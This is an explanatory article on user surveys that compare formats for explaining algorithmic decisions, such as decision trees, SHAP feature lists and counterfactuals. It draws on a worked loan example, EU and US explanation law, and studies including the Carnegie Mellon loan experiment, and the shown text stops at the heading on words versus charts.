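# User surveys that compare explanation formats for algorithmic decisions

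## What are explanation formats, and why are users asked to rate them?

An explanation format is the form in which people receive the reasons for an algorithm's decision. When an algorithm decides on a loan, for example, the bank can give the applicant the reasons in a sentence, a flow chart, or a ranked list of the facts that counted most, or it can name a change that would have reversed the decision. Formats are easy to compare because the decision can stay the same while the format changes. Researchers show people one decision explained in different ways and ask how understandable, fair, satisfying or trustworthy they find it.

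The same formats appear in medicine and recruitment, but a loan is a convenient example. Nina, an invented applicant, wants to borrow €8,000 for a car. She earns €32,000 a year, owes €14,000 on other loans and has missed one payment in the past two years. The bank rejects her application.

### How a decision tree and a neural network decide

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. Software builds one from records of past loans. It looks for the single test that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who did not, splits the records there, and repeats the search inside each branch until more splitting stops helping. Suppose Nina's bank ended up with three tests:

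1. Has the applicant missed two or more payments in the past two years? If yes, refuse. If no, go to test 2.
2. Does the applicant owe more than €10,000? If no, approve. If yes, go to test 3.
3. Does the applicant earn at least €40,000? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

Nina's answers are no, yes and no, so the bank refuses her application. Those three lines are the entire model, so anyone who can follow the chart can work out the result for any other applicant.

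A neural network reaches its decision by arithmetic. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up in small units, and passes the results on to further units until a score comes out. A toy version with two units is small enough to do by hand. With income and debts in tens of thousands of euros, Nina's inputs are 3.2, 1.4 and 1 missed payment. The first unit takes income, subtracts debts and subtracts 1, which gives 0.8. The second adds debts to missed payments and subtracts 1, which gives 1.4. (A unit whose sum falls below zero passes on zero.) The network then computes

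score = 30 + 20 × first unit − 10 × second unit = 30 + 16 − 14 = 32.

The bank approves scores of 50 or above, so Nina is turned down here too. In a real network, training adjusts the weights step by step until the scores fit what happened to past borrowers, so nobody picks the weights by hand.

Even in this toy network, a missed payment doesn't lower every score by the same amount. Nina's lowers hers by 10 points, but it wouldn't change the score of someone with no debts, because the second unit would still be at zero. Real networks have far more weights, and their units feed other units, so a full printout would be useless to her. A bank that relies on such a network therefore has to show a neural-network summary, a simplified account such as a diagram or a list of the inputs that weighed most. A separate tool usually produces the summary after training, and Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025)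 stress in *Explaining Explainability*, a paper on credit scoring, that the result is an approximation.

Bauer and colleagues point out that simple models, such as decision trees, sort borrowers coarsely and may give similar scores to people whose real risks differ substantially. More complex models can pick up patterns that help applicants with short credit histories, such as young adults and recent migrants. A simple model can do just as well when the relationship it models is simple, but the researchers doubt that this is true of credit markets.

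### One refusal in six formats

Here are the explanations Nina might receive. The tree and the written rule come from the bank's decision tree, and the feature-importance list and the counterfactual come from the network.

| Format | What Nina receives |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "We cannot offer you this loan." |
| Verbal explanation | "We refused your application because your existing debts are high for your income." |
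| Decision tree | The chart of three tests, perhaps with her own path marked |
| Feature importance | Existing debts −17, income −16, missed payment −9 |
| Counterfactual explanation | "We would have approved the loan if you had owed €8,000 instead of €14,000." |
| Written rule | "If an applicant owes more than €10,000 and earns less than €40,000, refuse." |

A verbal explanation uses ordinary sentences, whether they come from a person, a template or a language model. A written rule is an if-then statement. The rule here follows the last branch of the tree.

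The numbers in the feature-importance list look more solid than they are. Feature importance is a score for how much each input contributed to a decision. Nina's list follows the logic of SHAP, a widely used method that uses arithmetic from game theory. The method starts with a reference applicant who earns €40,000, owes €8,000 and has missed no payments, whom the network scores at 74. It then swaps in Nina's facts one at a time and records how much the score changes. Her debts lower the score by 16 points if they go in before the missed payment and by 18 if they go in after it, so the method averages over every possible order and gets 17. The three contributions add up to −42, the exact change from 74 to Nina's 32.

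This example uses one reference applicant, but SHAP proper uses a set of background applicants, and the choice of background affects the explanation. If the reference applicant also earned €32,000, income would drop out of Nina's list, even though the network would be the same. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could pick background data that plays down the influence of a sensitive trait such as gender. They also warn against reading the numbers as predictions of how much the score would change if an input changed. Nina's missed payment is listed at −9, but a clean record would add 10 points, and her score of 42 would still be below the cutoff.

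A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Software finds one by altering the inputs and rerunning the model, looking for a small change that flips the outcome. For Nina, either cutting her debts to €8,000 or earning €41,000 would bring the score to exactly 50. Both explanations are true, and the bank chooses which to send. Bauer and colleagues warn that a bank could use this choice to stress what the applicant should have done and leave out a counterfactual that would expose unlawful discrimination.

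The formats also differ in how much of the system they cover. A global explanation describes how the system decides in general, and a local explanation describes why it decided one case as it did. The full tree is global because it applies to Nina's neighbour as well as to her. Her own path through it (no, yes, no) is local. Her feature-importance list and her counterfactual are also local, and her neighbour would get different ones. Averaging such lists over thousands of applicants gives a global picture of which features the network relies on, but counterfactuals can't be combined in this way. The written rule is between local and global, since it covers everyone with large debts and a modest income but nobody else. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal mostly needs a local explanation, while developers and banking supervisors need a global one to look for discrimination across many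 cases.

A tree can be the model itself, as at Nina's bank, or a simplified copy of another model. Suppose the bank decides with the network but shows Nina the tree because it is easier to read. The tree is right about her refusal, but it wrongly implies that she would get the loan if she owed €9,000. The network would still refuse her, with a score of 47. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states the real basis of the decision. Nina could not tell from the page that this tree lacks it.

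Besides the six formats, *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) lists explanations by example, where the system shows a past case that resembles the new one or a case typical of its category.

### How a survey experiment compares them

A survey experiment begins with a short scenario like Nina's story. Participants read that they, or someone like her, applied for a loan and that an algorithm refused it. A computer randomly assigns each participant to a format. With 300 participants and the six formats above, about fifty people would read the sentence, fifty would study the tree, and fifty would see only the refusal. This last group is the no-explanation condition, the baseline for comparing the other formats. Random assignment keeps people from choosing the format that suits them, so the groups should be alike on average in education, temperament and experience with banks. If their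 answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, the format is the likely cause. A 2020 loan study at Carnegie Mellon University compared decision-tree and neural-network explanations with no explanation.

Most of the answers are ratings. Participants rate how much they agree with statements such as "I understand this decision" or "The bank treated the applicant fairly" on a numbered scale, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Researchers average the ratings in each group and compare the averages.

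In the design just described, each participant sees one format, which makes it between-subjects. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several formats and can compare them. This needs fewer people, because someone who habitually ticks 6 does so for every format, so the habit doesn't affect the comparison. However, each format affects how participants see the next. A tree may look fussy straight after a plain sentence but reasonable on its own, so researchers vary the order. Neither design is better for every purpose. A between-subjects design matches the situation of a real applicant, who gets one letter from the bank and has nothing to compare it with, while a within-subjects design is closer to the choice a designer faces.

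Jin and colleagues had 32 laypeople select, rank and comment on explanation formats in four settings: buying a house, using a self-driving car, checking their risk of diabetes and preparing for an exam. A group that small is more useful for learning why people like a format than for estimating how many do. The researchers asked laypeople partly because engineers had designed most explanation methods for other engineers, who want to find faults in a model. Jin and colleagues collected ten goals that ordinary users may have instead, including checking for bias, improving their own outcome and explaining a decision to somebody else. A format that helps with one of these goals may do little for another.

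A participant who agrees with "I understand this decision" has given the researchers reported understanding. Measured understanding is performance on questions with right answers. One common kind of question is forward prediction, in which people use an explanation to predict what the system will do next. For example: would the bank approve Nina if she owed €9,000? If the bank decides by the tree, the answer is yes. If it decides by the network, the answer is no, and a participant who had studied the tree as a stand-in for the network could rate their understanding at 7 out of 7 and still get the question wrong. (Rating scales have weaknesses of their own, even as measures of opinion.)

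Trust ratings have the same problem, because a high rating is good only if the system is trustworthy. A loan officer or doctor needs calibrated trust, which is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. Researchers can check for this only if they know which decisions were mistaken.

### The legal demand for explanations

Banks and software firms might test explanation formats for commercial reasons, but the law also requires them to explain some decisions. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is fully automated. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to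 a right to an explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

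The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from meeting it. The Court reasoned that people cannot contest a decision if they cannot understand the reasons for it. An agency that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

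The judgment does not prescribe a format, but the Court remarked that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Bauer and colleagues take this to mean that the Court had a local, counterfactual explanation in mind. That seems a fair reading, although the wording only permits such an explanation. By the same reasoning, Nina's bank could not meet its duty by sending her the weights of a full-sized network, but the sentence about owing €8,000 would have a good chance of meeting it. A tree that imitates the network is a less clear case, because it is intelligible but does not describe what the bank actually applied. Whether recipients can understand a given text or chart is an empirical question, which user surveys can help answer.

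National courts may require a different kind of explanation. Bauer and colleagues describe a 2025 judgment in which the Regional Court of Bayreuth, Germany, ordered a credit bureau to disclose the weight of each item of data and what the score would have been without it, which is closer to a feature-importance list. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks.

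The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a further right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in an annex to the Act. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. BEUC also wants the Court's account of "meaningful information" to apply to the newer right, and has asked for official guidelines on that right.

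The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An amending law published that July, the AI Omnibus, did not change the wording of Article 86. But the adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and the law firm Cobalt names creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already, but the classification rules it depends on do not. These dates suggest that a refused borrower can probably do little with Article 86 before December 2027 and has to rely on the GDPR until then.

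## What did the Carnegie Mellon loan study find?

Laws that entitle people to a meaningful explanation presuppose that someone knows what a good one looks like. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Good Explanation for Algorithmic Transparency*, pointed out that surprisingly little research had examined this. They started from pragmatic theories of explanation in the philosophy of science, which hold that the quality of an explanation depends on the goals of the person who receives it. Nina wants to know what to change before she applies again, while a banking supervisor reviewing the same refusal wants to know whether the bank treats men and women alike. The sentence about owing €8,000 is a good explanation for Nina but nearly useless to the supervisor, even though it is true.

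Lu and colleagues used this premise to build a framework of the features of an explanation that might matter to its recipient, drawing on psychology, ethics and computer science. They then ran a large experiment to show how a firm could apply the framework.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 1,205 adults in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants imagined applying for a loan to buy a new car, with a regional bank using an algorithm to decide. The questions drew on the German Credit Data, a public collection of 1,000 profiles of good and bad credit risks.

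Participants were randomly assigned to get the loan or be refused it, so those who got it were not better applicants than those who didn't. They were also randomly assigned to see either one of six versions of an explanation or only the outcome. The versions differed in the information they gave, such as how employment, the length of the credit or the instalment rate had affected the decision. All participants then rated understanding, intuitiveness, fairness and satisfaction.

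The experiment tests the premise only loosely. All the participants imagined the same goal, getting a car loan, and the closest they came to having different goals was that some were approved and others denied. An approved applicant needs little from an explanation, while a denied applicant may want to contest the decision or apply again. A satisfaction rating doesn't show whether the explanation would have helped them do either.

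The conference proceedings contain only an abstract. The findings appear in a Carnegie Mellon University news release, *New Framework Helps Consumers Understand Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), which omits the means, effect sizes, group sizes, rating scales and text of the six versions. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) mention that Lu and colleagues compared a verbal explanation with other formats, including the decision tree and the neural network. The release doesn't include the verbal explanation's wording or ratings, though a plain sentence is the easiest format for a bank to send. If the researchers divided the participants evenly over two outcomes and seven conditions, each group had about 86 people, so the study could have missed small differences.

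### How the participants rated the explanations

Participants who got the loan rated the explanation more positively than those who did not, whichever version they saw. The researchers surmised that people with good news may not care about explanations, and according to the release, firms should work on the explanations they give with refusals. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), another study of loan explanations, one participant similarly remarked that "the customer doesn't care what might have happened" after an approval. But indifference would not obviously lead to high ratings, and a simpler reading is that the ratings partly measured how people felt about getting the loan.

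Among participants who got the loan, those who saw the decision tree gave less positive ratings than those who saw no explanation. This also suggests that participants who got the loan were not indifferent to the explanation format.

It is unclear what participants who received no explanation were rating. The release describes the ratings as being of "the explanation (i.e., the algorithm)", but these participants had learned only that they had the loan, so they presumably had to imagine the algorithm. If so, the study compared ratings of an algorithm that participants had seen explained with ratings of one they could imagine to be as sophisticated as they liked.

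Among participants who did not get the loan, the neural-network explanation did better than no explanation on intuitiveness and fairness only when it had both a global and a local part. For Nina, the global part might state how much debts and missed payments matter across all the bank's applicants, and the local part might list how much each factor contributed to her own result. According to the release, this suggests that combining an overview with a personal explanation may add value.

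That may be right, but the reported comparison doesn't establish it. Suppose the local part alone raised fairness ratings by 0.3 points and both parts together raised them by 0.4. The larger gain could be statistically significant and the smaller one not, even though the two hardly differ. To show that the combination matters, the researchers would have to compare it directly with each part alone. The release doesn't include that comparison or the results for understanding and satisfaction.

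Other studies suggest that combining local and global explanations is less dependable. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts reviewing explanations of loan refusals preferred the local ones because they were clearer and more intuitive, and found the global ones uninformative.

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* found nearly the reverse of the Carnegie Mellon result. It studied 103 people in an online course whose classmates graded their essays. An algorithm then corrected the grades for harsh or lenient graders. Some learners saw only the final grade, others also read how the correction worked, and a third group read that explanation and saw their own raw grades and the adjustments. Among learners whose grade was well below the one they had given themselves, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the general procedure and 2.77 with the procedure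 plus personal data. The procedure resembles a global explanation and the personal data a local one, so here the combination did worst. Kizilcec suspected that the raw grades either confused people or drew their attention back to an outcome they thought unfair. The groups were small and raw grades are not reasons, but this is still evidence against a general rule of giving people both kinds of explanation.

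None of the three Carnegie Mellon findings in the release is about trust or use, although Joy Lu, who led the study, describes the framework there as a guide to fostering trust and encouraging use. The proceedings abstract lists understanding, usage intention and trust as the perceptions under study, and the working-paper abstract of *Good Explanation for Algorithmic Transparency* lists understanding, fairness and trust.

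### Does a decision tree look too simple for a bank?

According to the release, one reason the tree did poorly may be that a picture of a decision tree makes the system look too simple, when people expect a firm to use something more sophisticated. The release does not indicate that the researchers asked participants whether the tree looked too simple, so this explanation is a hypothesis rather than a finding.

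The most direct support comes from an experiment on demand forecasting. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, asked 509 people to forecast demand for ten products from charts of past demand. The participants then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the algorithm:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast)

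Someone who starts at 900, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 950 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Everyone received the same advice. One group was told nothing about where it came from, another was told that the algorithm averaged the past ten periods, and another was given a description of a neural network that produced the same numbers.

| What participants saw | Weight on advice | Reported understanding (1 to 7) | Complexity (4 = appropriate) | Average forecast error (units) |
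|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 49.3% | 3.65 | not asked | 111 |
| Advice and the simple average | 36.5% | 6.36 | 3.02 | 135 |
| Advice and the neural network | 55.6% | 4.64 | 4.55 | 107 |

People understood the average best but used it least, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The algorithm's error was 66 units, so all three groups would have done better, on average, to copy it. Among participants who saw how the advice was produced, the weight they gave it fell by about 15 percentage points for each point by which they rated the algorithm too simple. Rating it too complex made no significant difference. Once the researchers accounted for these individual ratings, it no longer mattered which of the two algorithms a person had seen.

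An earlier paper by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, *Keep It Mystic?*, similarly found in an experiment that explaining a simple but optimal forecasting rule raised understanding but lowered both the perceived value of the advice and its use. The journal version of the later work, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), describes the overall pattern as a plateau, in which seeming too simple does severe harm but seeming too complex has no significant effect.

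People can hold simplicity against an algorithm even when the simple method is the best available. It is harder to tell whether they did so in the loan study. Haubitz and colleagues asked about complexity after the final forecasts, so participants who had ignored the advice may have justified themselves by calling the algorithm too simple. Participants who thought they saw a trend in the chart may also have objected to an average because it seemed the wrong method, not because it was simple. Unlike a forecaster, who can ignore a tool, a borrower also has to live with the bank's decision.

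The release reports the penalty for the tree only among people who got the loan. This is hard to explain if the tree seemed too crude for a bank, because it should have seemed at least as crude to people who were refused. Perhaps a refusal with no explanation was already rated so low that the tree couldn't score much lower, or perhaps unsuccessful applicants were glad to get any reason. The release doesn't give their ratings of the tree.

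#### Surprise

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, also found a penalty among satisfied people, though in a very different system. They had 41 people write about an emotional experience while a meter showed how positive the system rated the text. Some saw only the meter, while others also saw each word the system recognised in a colour that showed its contribution to the rating. The colours lowered the meter's perceived accuracy when it agreed with the writer's own view and raised it when the two disagreed strongly. Satisfied users had started to notice flaws. One complained that the system took "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled".

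On this account, approved borrowers have no reason to doubt the bank until a chart gives them something to inspect. Any visible flaw could then raise doubts, even if the chart doesn't look simple. But a neural-network explanation should then bother approved borrowers too, and the release mentions the penalty only for the tree. It is also unclear whether the participants had expected approval.

Other experiments don't find that explanations put satisfied people off. Kizilcec's learners trusted the grading about equally at every level of detail if their grade matched their expectations. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes a 2026 study in which 227 single people used an invented dating site that promised five top matches. Those who got five trusted the site without needing an explanation, while those who got two wanted a detailed one. Because this doesn't show that explanations harm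 satisfied people's trust, only Springer and Whittaker's small study supports the surprise account's most important claim.

#### Effort

Reading a flow chart takes effort, and someone who already has the loan has little reason to do it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2019), in which 1,000 users worked out by hand what different models would do, found decision trees easier to follow than neural networks. For the loan study, however, the relevant comparison is between reading a tree and reading nothing.

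Ramon and colleagues provide better evidence against the idea that good news makes people unwilling to put effort into reading. In their larger study, 960 people chose between pairs of explanations for a laptop loan or a mortgage, and mostly preferred explanations with six features to those with three. Their estimates imply that, other things being equal, a typical respondent would choose the longer version about 68% of the time after a successful application for a laptop loan, and 52% after an unsuccessful one. If good news made people unwilling to read, the difference should run the other way. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) also compares shorter and longer explanations, such as "even if" statements about a loan with or without a reason attached, and its subtitle describes the longer ones as those "that People Prefer". However, both studies asked people to compare two texts,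 so reading was the task, and actual borrowers may be less patient.

#### Disagreement with the rule

A decision tree shows people exactly how the bank decided, and they may object to it. A participant might think it silly for a loan to depend on the length of the credit, even if that test came out in their favour. The no-explanation group saw no method to object to. Explaining only an algorithm's purpose also hides its method, and *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) found that people judged such explanations to be fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means.

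This rival interpretation is hard to dismiss because it overlaps with the authors' own. The complaint "This ignores too much about me" is about both the rule and its simplicity. We can't tell from the loan study how many participants had a particular test in mind and how many disliked the whole idea of a flow chart.

### What data would separate the accounts?

Some of the necessary data should already exist, since Lu and colleagues collected four ratings, but the release reports only that the tree did "less positively". If simplicity was the problem, the tree should have scored well on understanding and badly on satisfaction, much as the simple average did with forecasters. If effort was the problem, understanding should have been low too. If participants disagreed with the rule, the fairness ratings should show it most clearly. Ratings from participants without a loan would also help, because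 if surprise was the problem, the tree should have done relatively better among people whose expectations the bank had disappointed.

A new experiment could show everyone the same tree, telling half the participants that it is the bank's whole system and the other half that it summarises a much larger one. The tree, the visible rule and the reading time would be the same for both groups, so a difference between them would suggest that perceived simplicity matters. To test effort, the researchers could put the same path through the tree into a sentence and record how long people spend on each version. To test surprise, they would have to ask participants beforehand whether they expected the loan and what kind of system they thought the bank used.

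To test whether disagreement with a rule affects ratings, a survey needs to show two different rules in the same format. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes such a design for credit refusals. Respondents saw the bank's decision as a sum of points, and in one version they learned that women received fewer points than men. Because the format is the same in both versions, a difference in ratings would come from what people think of the rule. Applied to a decision tree, with both successful and unsuccessful applicants, the design would test whether low ratings reflect dislike of the tree as an explanation or of the bank's policy.

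No one appears to have directly replicated the Carnegie Mellon experiment. The closest study, by Ramon and colleagues, also used loan scenarios, but it compared feature-importance lists with counterfactuals and had neither a decision tree nor a no-explanation group. The evidence for the tree's penalty therefore comes from one experiment, and the cause of the penalty is still a guess.

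## Which format do users rate highest?

The decision tree's rank varies widely between comparisons, which suggests that people don't dislike decision trees in general. Medical students ranked it first out of five displays, while online workers ranked it sixth out of eight. The ranks of other formats also vary, partly because researchers use the same name for displays that look quite different.

### Seven explanation types and a baseline

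The broadest comparison comes from Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They had 286 people on Mechanical Turk answer multiple-choice questions with help from a virtual agent, pictured as a small robot. Each question followed a short story and required common sense. In one story, a new runner gets hurt a week before a marathon, and the participant has to say whether he injured his elbow, neck, knee or back.

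The agent suggested an answer and explained it in seven of the eight groups. Participants then gave their own answer and saw the correct one. In the main part of the study, the agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 questions, and its explanations on those questions supported the wrong answer.

Each participant saw only one format, with about 36 people per group. After each question, participants rated a single statement about whether they understood the reasoning behind that suggestion. At the end, they rated 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", on a seven-point scale. The researchers reversed the scores for negatively worded statements and added up all 30, so totals could range from 30 to 210.

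| Format | What the agent showed | Questionnaire total | Single statement, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A sentence on how the story would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to win | 177 | 51 |
| Similar cases | Three earlier stories with their answers | 172 | 57 |
| Verbal | A sentence naming the most relevant feature of the story | 170 | 52 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 | 54 |
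| Expert vote | A sentence giving the share of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 65 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 54 |
| No explanation | The suggestion only | 158 | 44 |
| Probability scores | A table with the probability of each answer | 145 | 35 |

The tree came sixth on the questionnaire, slightly ahead of no explanation, but people who got the loan in the Carnegie Mellon study rated it below no explanation. Most of the gaps in the table are too small to support a ranking. Probability scores did significantly worse than every other kind of explanation, and the counterfactual did significantly better than no explanation. No other difference in the questionnaire totals was significant. Even the 13-point gap between the counterfactual and the tree averages less than half a point on the seven-point scale for each of the 30 statements.

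People also disagreed more about the tree than about any other explanation except probability scores. Its total scores had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 42 for probability scores, 24 for the counterfactual, and 18 for both similar cases and the verbal explanation. The tree may suit some readers much better than others, but with groups this small, a few very low scores could also produce this spread.

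The same people, in the same experiment, ranked the formats very differently on the single statement. The expert vote came first, significantly ahead of both the counterfactual and the verbal explanation, while the tree rose to third and the counterfactual fell from first to sixth. Silva and colleagues treat these results with caution because they rest on one statement rather than a full questionnaire. They suggest that the expert vote's explanation, "85% of experts agreed on this answer", lets people infer how the agent chose. That sentence doesn't help with the story itself, which may be why it did only moderately well on a questionnaire that also asked whether the explanations were useful for answering.

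Participants who saw the tree also agreed with the agent's wrong suggestions more than those who saw feature importance or the verbal explanation. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong advice in their answers or in how much they trusted the agent.

The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, without using a real model, and improved them in pilot studies with 54 people. This makes the comparison fair, because a bad algorithm couldn't lower any format's ratings, but it also means that users saw each format at its best. Software won't always generate counterfactuals as sensible as those a researcher would write.

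### Trees beside formulas and black boxes

Other researchers have asked people to rate whole models, each shown in its natural format. Textbooks and research papers often arrange models along a curve, with neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and linear regression at the other. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) tested whether users see the models that way.

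They recruited medical students through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to imagine being a physician who could not delegate the case. After exclusions, 100 students judged models that predict heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, and 101 judged models that look for tumours in brain scans. Each student rated the explanations of five models on a seven-point scale:

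- a decision tree, five or six levels deep
- a random forest, which combines the results of 100 trees
- a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results
- a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between sick and healthy patients
- a neural network with no explanation at all

The students did not learn how accurate the models were, so accuracy could not sway their ratings.

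Some of the same researchers had run a similar survey earlier, with a wider range of tasks. In *I DON'T GET IT, BUT IT SEEMS VALID!*, Herm, Wanner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 165 people about models that predict the quality of a wine, the number of buns a bakery will sell, or the remaining life of a turbine. This survey included the same five kinds of model and added a neural network explained with SHAP. In the questionnaire, *AI for Decision Support System*, participants rated the statement "The presented explanations are good" for each model, again on a seven-point scale, and then chose the model they would want as a support system.

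The table compares the two studies. Its last two columns come from the individual responses in the 2021 study's supplementary material.

| Display | Heart disease, median | Brain scans, median | Wine, buns and turbines, average | First choice (of 165 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 21 |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 | 4.8 | 29 |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 23 |
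| Neural network, unexplained | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 17 |
| Neural network with SHAP | not included | not included | 5.0 | 50 |

The medical students clearly preferred trees, rating the single tree and the random forest significantly above the other models for both the scans and heart disease. They rated the tree and the forest similarly, although a forest of 100 trees should be far harder to follow than one tree. The researchers suspect that the forest did so well because the students never saw all of its trees. If so, the ratings reflect only the part of the model they saw.

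The tree's median rating was two points lower for brain scans than for heart disease. A tree for heart disease can test facts that any medical student recognises. A scan consists of thousands of pixels, and testing the brightness of one explains very little, even if the tree is just as tidy.

In the 2021 survey, the tree had no such advantage. It scored about the same as the support vector machine and a little below linear regression. The explained network came first on both measures, and twice as many people chose it as chose the tree. According to the technical notes, *Technical Realization*, the network's explanation had a global and a local part, like the successful neural-network explanation in the Carnegie Mellon study. Again, the published results don't show how well either part would have done alone.

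The two measures in the 2021 survey, ratings and choices, can also give different results. The tree's average rating barely changed between tasks, at about 4.6 for wine, 4.5 for buns and 4.4 for turbines. But 12 of the 55 people in the wine group and 11 of the 53 in the bakery group chose it, compared with only 2 of the 57 in the turbine group. People will apparently rate an explanation as fairly good even if they would not choose it, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

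#### Which display confuses people?

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property, and asked about confusion as well as understanding. The school group looked at models that predict which pupils will fail, and the property group looked at models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

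Everyone first read an overview of the system that included its global feature importance. Participants then saw a tree diagram, the formula of a linear regression, or a random forest with or without a SHAP chart. The forest without SHAP isn't a true no-explanation condition, because people who saw it already knew which inputs mattered most overall. Each person judged two systems, one of which was always a random forest, and rated eight statements about each on a five-point scale. Three of the statements were about being confused.

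The paper is inconsistent about the ratings. Its results section reports that both groups found the interpretable models (the tree and the formula) significantly more confusing than the random forests, but its discussion section reports no statistical difference between the two kinds of model on any measure, including confusion.

The counts from the education study are more informative than either statement because they are given separately for each of the four displays. Bell and colleagues counted people as confused if their average rating on the confusion statements was at least 4 out of 5.

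| Display in the education study | People who rated it | Confused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, overview only | 69 | 14 | 20% |
| Decision tree | 83 | 22 | 27% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| Linear regression formula | 77 | 41 | 53% |

Grouping the tree and the formula together as interpretable models hides a large difference between them. The formula confused about half of the people who saw it, while the tree confused fewer than the SHAP chart did. At least among these school workers, any complaint about interpretable models seems to be mostly about formulas. Bell and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that extra information can overload people. That fits the good result for the overview alone, but it fits the tree less well, since a tree diagram also adds information and confused only slightly more people than the overview did.

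These counts also conflict with the 2021 survey, where linear regression did better than the tree. One possible reason is that Bell and colleagues showed people a formula, while the 2021 participants saw charts for linear regression. Some of those participants complained that the charts were hard to read, but a chart is still less intimidating than an equation to someone who has not used equations since school.

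### One neural network, explained in several ways

When each format comes with a different model, people may be rating the model rather than the format. Herm and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment in 2022 by using only their most accurate brain-scan model, a neural network that was right 89% of the time. They showed it to 98 people with five different explanations and with none. Every explanation came with a short description in words.

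| What people saw | Median rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The areas of this scan that mattered for the prediction | 6 |
| Similar scans with the network's predictions for them | 6 |
| The areas of this scan that did not matter | 5 |
| A changed scan that would lead to a different prediction | 4 |
| The areas that matter to the network in general | 3 |
| No explanation | 2 |

The first explanation shows feature importance as a picture, and the fourth is a counterfactual. A counterfactual came first in Silva and colleagues' study, but here it beat only the global explanation and the blank. The two counterfactuals had little in common. Silva and colleagues' participants read a sentence about an everyday story, whereas these participants had to compare two brain scans and work out what the difference meant.

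Similar cases came second in Silva and colleagues' questionnaire and joint first here, with very different material. This is one of the few results that recur across studies, though it rests on only two. Examples are also easy to use, because readers need only judge whether two stories or two scans are alike, without knowing anything about models.

The researchers argue more broadly that people prefer explanations that take little effort to process, which would explain why the local formats did well and the global one did poorly. Herm (2023) summarizes this and later work in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* and reports that local explanations also did best in a separate study of mental effort.

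The top score may instead reflect medical students' agreement with the diagnosis. Highlighting the important areas of a scan often means pointing at the tumour, and the students can check for themselves whether the highlighted patch looks like one. Herm and colleagues note that the highlighting supported people's own perception of the tumour's size and location. Nina's list of debts, income and missed payments offers no comparable check, so the result may not extend to loans.

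Clinicians in a 2026 study also rated feature importance (also called feature attribution) above counterfactuals. Their agreement that an explanation had raised their trust was 0.54 for feature importance, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. However, the question was about trust rather than clarity, and in Silva and colleagues' experiment the format had no significant effect on trust.

### Do people prefer words to charts?

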